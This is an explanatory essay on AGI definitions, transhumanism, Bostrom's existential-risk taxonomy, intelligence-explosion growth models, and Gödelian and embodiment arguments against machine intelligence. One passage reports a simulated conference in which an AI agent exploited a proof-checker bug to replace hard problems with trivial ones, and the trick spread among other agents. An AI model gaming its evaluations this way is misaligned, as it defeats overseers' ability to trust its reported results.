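# Transhumanism, superintelligence and existential risk: whether artificial general intelligence is achievable and desirable

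## What AGI, superintelligence and transhumanism mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across most cognitive work. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, perhaps becoming posthumans, beings whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A fairly small circle of transhumanists developed much of the vocabulary that people, including those who find transhumanism repellent, now use to argue about advanced AI.

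### Possible, soon, desirable

The argument is about whether machines can match and surpass human intelligence in general, when they might do so, and whether anyone should want them to. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the question of whether AGI will transform society "analytically prior" to whether it will help or harm. They complain that public debate usually skips the first question and focuses on extinction.

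People can agree that AGI is achievable and still disagree about whether it is desirable. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treats general AI as achievable and wants it in as many hands as possible, though he warns that a few companies could end up holding the power. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sees much the same progress but draws the opposite conclusion. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists tests on which AI systems have caught up with people, and its subtitle calls for closing "the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence".

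Others deny that AGI is achievable at all. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites the researcher Tim Dettmers as an example, though a person can hold this view and still wish AGI were achievable. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres doubt the science and also object to the aim. They trace techno-optimism and its transhumanism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics, according to Fisher and Severini.

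Even enthusiasts disagree about the timing of AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, while Ben Goertzel, who has championed thinking machines since the 1990s, says that OpenAI's Astra model still lacks a creative spark. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, but also recommends developing superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers.

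The questions are logically separate, but they influence each other in practice. Someone who believes that AGI is inevitable and close has a reason to race to build it, even if they doubt that it is good, because a less careful rival might get there first. Fisher and Severini criticize such believers on this point, arguing that confident forecasts create competitive pressure that helps make the forecasts come true.

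### Where the ideas came from

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The field thus aimed at general intelligence from the start, without needing the word "general". According to *Measuring AGI*, by the technoprogressive group Transpolitica, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A machine first beat the champion in a match forty years after that prediction.

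By the 1990s most of the field had retreated to narrower problems, and the minority who still talked of building thinking machines had a reputation as cranks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which Bostrom later cited for its warning about arms races. Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*

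Transhumanism developed alongside the ideas of AGI and superintelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, using it to mean that the human species can transcend itself and still remain human. The modern movement was more ambitious. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's conferences and mailing list brought together people interested in life extension, nanotechnology and machine minds, and More described transhumanism as a family of philosophies that would guide humanity towards a posthuman condition. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. The Transhumanist Declaration, from the same year, advocates the well-being of all sentience, including artificial intellects. The association's FAQ defines transhumanism as a movement that affirms "the possibility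 and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition". This definition combines the questions of whether such improvement is possible and whether it is desirable, which may partly explain why people have since had trouble separating them.

The third ingredient was the idea of a coming break in history, which Fisher and Severini trace to the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a near-vertical rise in human thought by about 2025. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its modern form as the "singularity", a point past which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In 1983 he argued that the event was more certain than the process that would cause it. His 1993 paper for NASA named three processes: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion (I. J. Good's 1965 idea of a feedback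 loop in which AI improves AI), and people's desire for competitive advantage.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn this into a law. He conceded that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, forming an S-curve. But he argued that each technology builds on the one before, so successive S-curves, each steeper than the last, add up to exponential growth overall. He traced this growth from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, and called the result destiny. Bostrom was more careful. In 2009 he made posthumanity conditional on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described how a superintelligent agent might emerge, behave and threaten humanity, and it did a great deal to persuade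 influential people that the danger was real. Fisher and Severini suspect that some of Kurzweil's sense of destiny survives in the book. They may be right, but an argument about what a badly designed agent would do can be sound regardless of what its author believes about the direction of history.

### Existential risk, and why a quiet future can count as a disaster

Bostrom published his 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to permanently and severely limit what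 that life could become.

The wording is broader than "human extinction" but narrower in one respect. If machines or altered descendants replaced humanity, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have ended, and whether a disaster had happened would depend on what those successors were like. The word "risk" is also subjective here. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some scientists at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although later knowledge showed that it could not.

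He then divides existential disasters into four kinds, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and by the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman:

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
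- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value.

All of Bostrom's definitions except that of the bang refer to posthumanity. Some crunches are terrible, such as a collapse from which a resource-starved society never recovers, but others need not be. Under "technological arrest", Bostrom includes the possibility that the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. People in such a world might live long and contented lives for a million years, yet by his definition they would be living in the aftermath of an existential disaster. He accepts that humanity has no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, because failing to develop technological civilisation is itself such a disaster.

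Transhumanism enters the concept of existential risk through crunches. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which tells people to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. If only extinction counted, permanently refusing to build superintelligence might satisfy the rule very well. If crunches also count, refusal is itself an existential disaster if it permanently prevents people from becoming posthuman. A reader who sees no special value in becoming posthuman can worry about bangs but not crunches, and will then judge a permanent ban quite differently from a transhumanist, even if both assign the same probability to every outcome.

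It would be unfair to Bostrom to give this too much weight, because he thought a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. His later essay *The Future of Humanity* sorts the possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, and "plateau" is a more neutral term than "crunch". Many people who now speak of existential risk from AI mean only extinction.

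### Four definitions of AGI

"Superintelligence" has kept a fairly steady meaning. A survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. The meaning of "AGI" has shifted, partly because, as Musser explains, generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who say "AGI" today often mean something superhuman as well as general.

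Four definitions matter most for reading the forecasts. OpenAI's 2018 charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are to think about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, has a more exact standard, which appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus uses a list of tests, in a question by Matthew Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested,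 and publicly announced?*

| Definition | Level to reach | What counts | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than "humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | None |
| HLMI | Better than human workers | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage | Cheaper than human workers |
| LEAP | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
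| Metaculus | A pass mark on each of four tests | Conversation, robotics, academic knowledge and programming | None |

To pass the Metaculus tests, a single unified system must do four things. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. According to Manifold's copy of the question, the single-system requirement is meant to rule out a system cobbled together from specialised parts.

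Clerk is a hypothetical commercial system that does all the desk work in every occupation as well as a 95th-percentile professional in 2025. It can keep a project going for months, and it costs three times as much as the person it replaces. It has no body and cannot control a robot.

Clerk meets LEAP's definition of AGI, at a cost well below the limit. It does not qualify as HLMI, because it costs more than a human worker and cannot fix a pipe. It also fails the Metaculus definition because it cannot assemble the model car, however well it does on the other three tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus question for this kind of requirement, because robotics lags and an AI could therefore do remote jobs and still not qualify.

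It is unclear whether Clerk counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter, because the charter does not specify whether "most" work means most tasks, most hours or most wages. It also does not specify which humans to compare the system with, a gap that Fletcher and Khan find in company definitions generally. They describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Clerk could reach that threshold through good sales, with no change in what it can do.

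Small differences in wording can also change whether a system counts as AGI. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article summarises its AGI standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Clerk, at the 95th percentile, meets the definition in the article's main text but not the one in the footnote. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, which Clerk would easily meet on any task it can do at a desk. No human has ever been able to meet LEAP's standard across every occupation.

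None of the four definitions in the table considers how a system acquired its skills. François Chollet, as summarised by Fletcher and Khan, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and holds that developers can "buy" high performance with enough data. If Clerk needed a very large number of examples to learn each new job, Chollet could reasonably deny that it was generally intelligent, even if its customers were replacing their accountants with it.

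A machine could also fail in the opposite way to Clerk. It might chat convincingly for two hours, build the model car and pass the exams and coding problems, but be unable to keep track of any project that lasts longer than a day. It would meet the Metaculus definition but not LEAP's. It would also fall far short of the working definition used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, because that definition includes "complex, months-long projects". A forecaster could therefore put the Metaculus date before or after the LEAP date without contradiction, depending on whether they expect dexterity or sustained work to be harder to build.

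## Arguments that machines could match and exceed human intelligence

Human brains already do all the work that the definitions of AGI describe. If a brain is a physical object, and a machine can imitate any physical object, then a machine could do that work too, however much money and time it might take to build.

### The argument from the brain

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out this argument in order to reject it. With one implicit step added, it runs as follows:

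1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired precision.
3. A machine that simulated a brain closely enough would behave as the brain does.
4. So nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing what a brain does.

Premise 2, known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is a conjecture that nobody has proved. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch extended the idea from procedures to physical systems. He showed that an ordinary computer cannot meet his strict standard for quantum systems, so his universal machine is a quantum computer. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar assumption widely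 accepted but "not entirely undisputed". It cites Roger Penrose, who suspects that consciousness depends on new physics that no computer could calculate.

If Penrose is right, premise 2 fails, but the conclusion might survive. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) points out that engineers could perhaps build artificial devices that exploit the same exotic processes as the brain. Such a device would still be a machine, though today's data centres would be the wrong kind.

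Anyone who denies premise 1 must hold that something non-physical steers the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for one this strong. Premise 3 concerns only behaviour, so it avoids John Searle and Ned Block's well-known objection that a simulated brain might have no mind. A machine with superhuman output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

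The argument's weak point is the phrase "in principle". Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to simulate a brain. But AI developers are not trying to simulate one, and Chalmers's second argument does not require it. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument would fail if evolution needed enormous luck. That is hard to judge, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was.

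### What a neural network can represent

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that even a very simple network can represent a very wide range of behaviour.

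Their result is the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f that turns one list of numbers into another, on a closed and bounded region K. Choose any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b),

whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in K. The weights are in A, b and C, and σ is the function that each hidden unit applies. It can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

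If intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, mapping what a system perceives to what it does, then some network can approximate it to any desired accuracy. But the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training on a finite set of examples will find the right weights.

Suppose a developer wants a network to reproduce a wave between 0 and 10, and has 20 measured points on it. Infinitely many continuous curves pass through those points. By the theorem, there is a network for every one of them, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to settle on the wave. It also doesn't guarantee what the network will do at 11. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. People have to discover by experiment whether training finds useful functions.

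### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

The argument from the brain supports only the claim that machines could match human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that they would go on to exceed it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought that human survival depended on building one early.

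Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to design. Chalmers, a philosopher, tried to make the argument precise enough for critics to see which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

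1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

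A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers includes disasters such as nuclear war, disinclination (people or machines might not want to go on) and active prevention. He keeps the definition narrow because if it covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivial. A person can accept the whole argument and still campaign for a ban on superintelligence, since a successful ban would be a defeater.

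The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since copying an average brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms are more promising because people can usually improve them.

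The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers also describes a case in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever, but their compounded gain would never exceed about 21%.

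Both calculations assume that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, which many people doubt. Chalmers therefore gives a version that doesn't need this assumption. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability will keep rising, and so will any ability that rises with it. Scientific skill might well be one of these abilities, but wisdom might not. On this version, an intelligence explosion could leave some human abilities unmatched.

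In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers does not overcome the case for scepticism. The dispute is largely about the size of the returns, which a simple equation can clarify.

### When feedback runs away

Let A measure how good AI software is, for instance how much research a fixed stock of computer chips can do. If AI does the research that improves AI, the speed of improvement depends on A itself:

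dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and p sets the strength of the feedback. Ord (2026) starts from this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* but writes the exponent as r.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that the first doubling takes a year. The second doubling, from 2 to 4, requires twice as large a gain. If p is ½, research is 1.41 times as fast as at the start, so the second doubling takes 1.41 years. If p is 1, research is twice as fast and the second doubling takes a year. If p is 2, research is four times as fast and the second doubling takes six months.

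| Returns | A after t years | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until A passes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (p = ½) | (1 + 0.414t)² | 23 years | About 74 years |
| Constant (p = 1) | 2^t | 1 year | About 10 years |
| Increasing (p = 2) | 1/(1 − t/2) | 17 hours | Just under 2 years |

With diminishing returns, A never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With constant returns, growth stays exponential. With increasing returns, A becomes infinite after two years. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a similar case, in which computers design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

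The value of p depends on two opposing effects, which Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth includes as exponents. In the model, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, so p = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore runs away if λ is greater than β. In Solomonoff's case, nobody duplicates work and ideas never get harder to find, so λ is 1 and β is 0.

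Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates of the ratio λ/β from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38. Using averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation.

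There are reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Jones's model sets λ at 1 or below, but the average estimate of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power was growing rapidly in the same period, so the estimates of researchers' contribution may include gains that came from more chips. The equation also gives infinite progress at about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up, so it must stop being accurate at some point close to the period of greatest interest. If A measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion only in the amount of research labour. Ord notes that this may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

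Ord's main objection to the infinities concerns what he calls generation time, the time taken by one pass around the feedback loop. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. If each loop takes some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. A can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

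Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so 17-hour doublings look unlikely unless developers find ways to improve a model without retraining it. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might instead pass through phases. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then settle into a much faster exponential rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. Machines' abilities would remain finite but could still far exceed people's.

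### Why the human level need not be the top

The equation sets no limit at the human level. Genewein and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, make a similar point using a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter devised. It is an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could specify, with simpler tasks counting for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, and the scale is continuous up to that score. No computer can run AIXI, and crude approximations need rapidly growing computing power for small gains. Average performance across all these tasks also may not matter much in the actual world.

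Clerk, the imaginary system that does desk work as well as a 95th-percentile professional, illustrates the practical advantages machines could have over people. A firm that wants a thousand good tax lawyers has to find people who have each trained for years, but it could train Clerk once and copy it, along with everything it had learned on the job. Faster chips would let each copy think faster, and current language models can already take in several books in seconds. Copies could also directly share what they learned, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

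Chan and colleagues estimate how many such AI workers there could be. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones, and Chan and colleagues concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

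Coordination might help many copies of an AI achieve more together. The head of a large company cannot talk to every employee, so information passes through layers of managers and gets lost on the way. An AI in charge of a million copies could talk to all of them more or less directly. But human organisations also benefit from having people who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models would gain from working together.

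### Routes from AGI to superintelligence, and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than Clerk's. Their standard for superintelligence is much higher than the usual one of beating the best individuals. A superintelligent system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time.

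| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, larger models and more data | How far greater scale turns into greater ability |
| New paradigms | Different architectures or training methods | Breakthroughs are very hard to predict |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up work, as firms and markets do | How group abilities emerge is poorly understood |
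| Recursive improvement | AI improves its own code, training data or division of labour | Gains could explode, fade out or do something in between |

Scaling is the only route with a long record to extrapolate from. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these give a little over elevenfold growth a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. Another decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. Even if each AGI stayed at the human level, billions of them running at high speed might together count as superintelligent. The harder question may be whether anyone could pay for the chips and energy for that long.

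Physics also limits computation. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, signals cannot travel faster than light, and a given amount of matter has a maximum computing speed. But Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near such limits, so the limits give little reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could stall well before these limits, because even the best possible silicon chip or neural network might fall far short of them.

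A machine could be far more intelligent than people without being omniscient. Some problems are hard for any intellect. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually halt, and perfect chess would require a search too large for any foreseeable computer. However, chess programs play far better than any human without playing perfectly.

Experiments look like a more serious obstacle. A drug trial or a new chip factory takes time however clever its designers are. AI research is mostly digital, but researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers do not know whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments sometimes predict the behaviour of large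 models well, and better methods might make them more reliable.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think this may be only a minor obstacle once AI can do the research, because a company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 within hours by moving computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. But more researchers would not shorten a slow experiment.

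Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, proposes a different limit, the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained only on science from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. If machines cannot form new concepts from raw observation, they might think very fast but only with human concepts. Even then, large groups of them might outperform human institutions on many tasks.

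Evaluation could also become a bottleneck. A system that improves itself needs a reliable way to recognize improvements, and people may struggle to grade work that is beyond their own ability. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace hard problems with trivial ones. The trick spread quickly among the agents, although some reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improving system with a similar fault in its tests could keep raising its scores without becoming more intelligent.

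The remaining bottleneck is political, because accidents, misuse or public anger might lead governments to slow AI development or cap its capabilities. This would be active prevention in Chalmers's sense. Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments could easily coordinate on this, because each would worry about falling behind its economic and military rivals.

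## Arguments that general machine intelligence is impossible or intractable

Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence, or that building one that did would take more computation than anyone will ever have. Slow experiments, scarce chips and government bans, by contrast, could delay superintelligence but would not make it impossible.

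### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's insight

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. For any such system S, he showed how to build a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So a consistent S cannot prove G, which is what G states, and G is therefore true.

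In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic applies fixed rules to fixed starting points, so it corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce the Gödel sentence of S.
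3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not a complete model of the human mind, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

If engineers added the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, they would create a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a rule that adds infinitely many Gödel sentences leaves out a further one. Lucas offered a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn, not a single proof that minds are better than machines.

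The problem with premise 3 is that the mathematician can see only that G is true if S is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, she must know that S is consistent. If S is supposed to describe her own mind, she must know that her own reasoning is free of contradictions. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either. Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his argument.

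Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could end up asserting anything, whereas people with inconsistent beliefs do not believe just anything. But a contradiction might lie so deep in a person's beliefs that the person never reasons from it, or people might reason by a logic in which not everything follows from a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that mathematicians have proved arithmetic consistent using assumptions from outside it. However, those assumptions must also be consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could check their own mind's consistency from outside it.

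Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty. To write down the Gödel sentence for a mind, someone must know the rules the mind follows. These could be too complex for any human to grasp, so people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument and gave a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths, so F is sound. F together with the assumption that I am F must be sound too, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, and by assumption I am that system. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

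Chalmers thought the weakest step was the claim that we can know our own reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott illustrated the problem with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which contained an error that nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose distinguished such correctable errors from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but McDermott found the distinction too vague to support the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) restates the Gödelian argument with explicit assumptions, including an idealised human who never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, though no such human is known to exist.

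In 1951 Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The theorem supports this claim, but Lucas and Penrose have not ruled out the second possibility. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls their argument "a thoroughly dead horse", which is harsh but seems about right.

Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem were sound, it would matter little for AGI. The limit applies only to machines that never contradict themselves, and language models often contradict themselves. A machine could also work a whole career in tax law without needing to assert the Gödel sentence of its own program.

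### Bodies, practical know-how and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligent behaviour depends on practical know-how, which people gain by having bodies and needs and by living in a world they share with others. A good waiter, for example, can tell that a couple are quarrelling and that the dessert menu should wait, though no manual covers the case. Dreyfus thought that nobody could turn all such know-how into explicit facts and rules, so he concluded that a computer that works only from facts and rules cannot be generally intelligent. Philosophy News treats his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, as the precursor of more recent claims that AGI is impossible.

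Dreyfus's argument was a powerful objection to the AI of its day, because programmers then wrote the facts and rules by hand. It applies less neatly to language models, which learn from examples and pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. To use it against them, a critic has to show that the know-how is missing from the examples too.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on two reasons to think so. One is Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding" problem, the question of whether the symbols inside a system connect to anything except other symbols. The other is George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's argument that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience. For example, people speak of prices going "up", perhaps because they have seen piles grow taller. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith add that much practical intelligence operates below consciousness, so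 no training data could capture it.

These points describe how humans acquire concepts, but they do not show that every intelligent system must acquire them the same way. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence anyone can study, which makes it hard to tell which of its features general intelligence requires.

Some evidence comes from tests of whether a system can work out what other people believe, a skill that children develop between the ages of three and four. In a 2024 study that Bakshi cites, GPT-4 models did at least as well as people on most such tasks. Another 2024 study found that language models did much worse when the questions were reworded to cause mistakes. These models are now old, and Bakshi leaves the matter open. Still, a system without a body evidently learned some of what looked like practical social knowledge, even if that knowledge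 was brittle.

Engineers can also supply embodiment by connecting a learning system to cameras, microphones and robot arms, and letting it learn what happens when it drops a cup. At most, then, the argument shows that a machine needs a body, and that machines without one will lag in hands-on work. That would be a bigger obstacle to HLMI than to AGI as LEAP defines it, which excludes physical tasks.

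People often confuse Dreyfus's argument with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and the person uses the rules to return sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

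Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the answers are good, so it gives no reason to expect machines to perform badly. He also did not rule out that machines could think. Rapaport (2024) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Searle accepted that human bodies, including brains, are machines.

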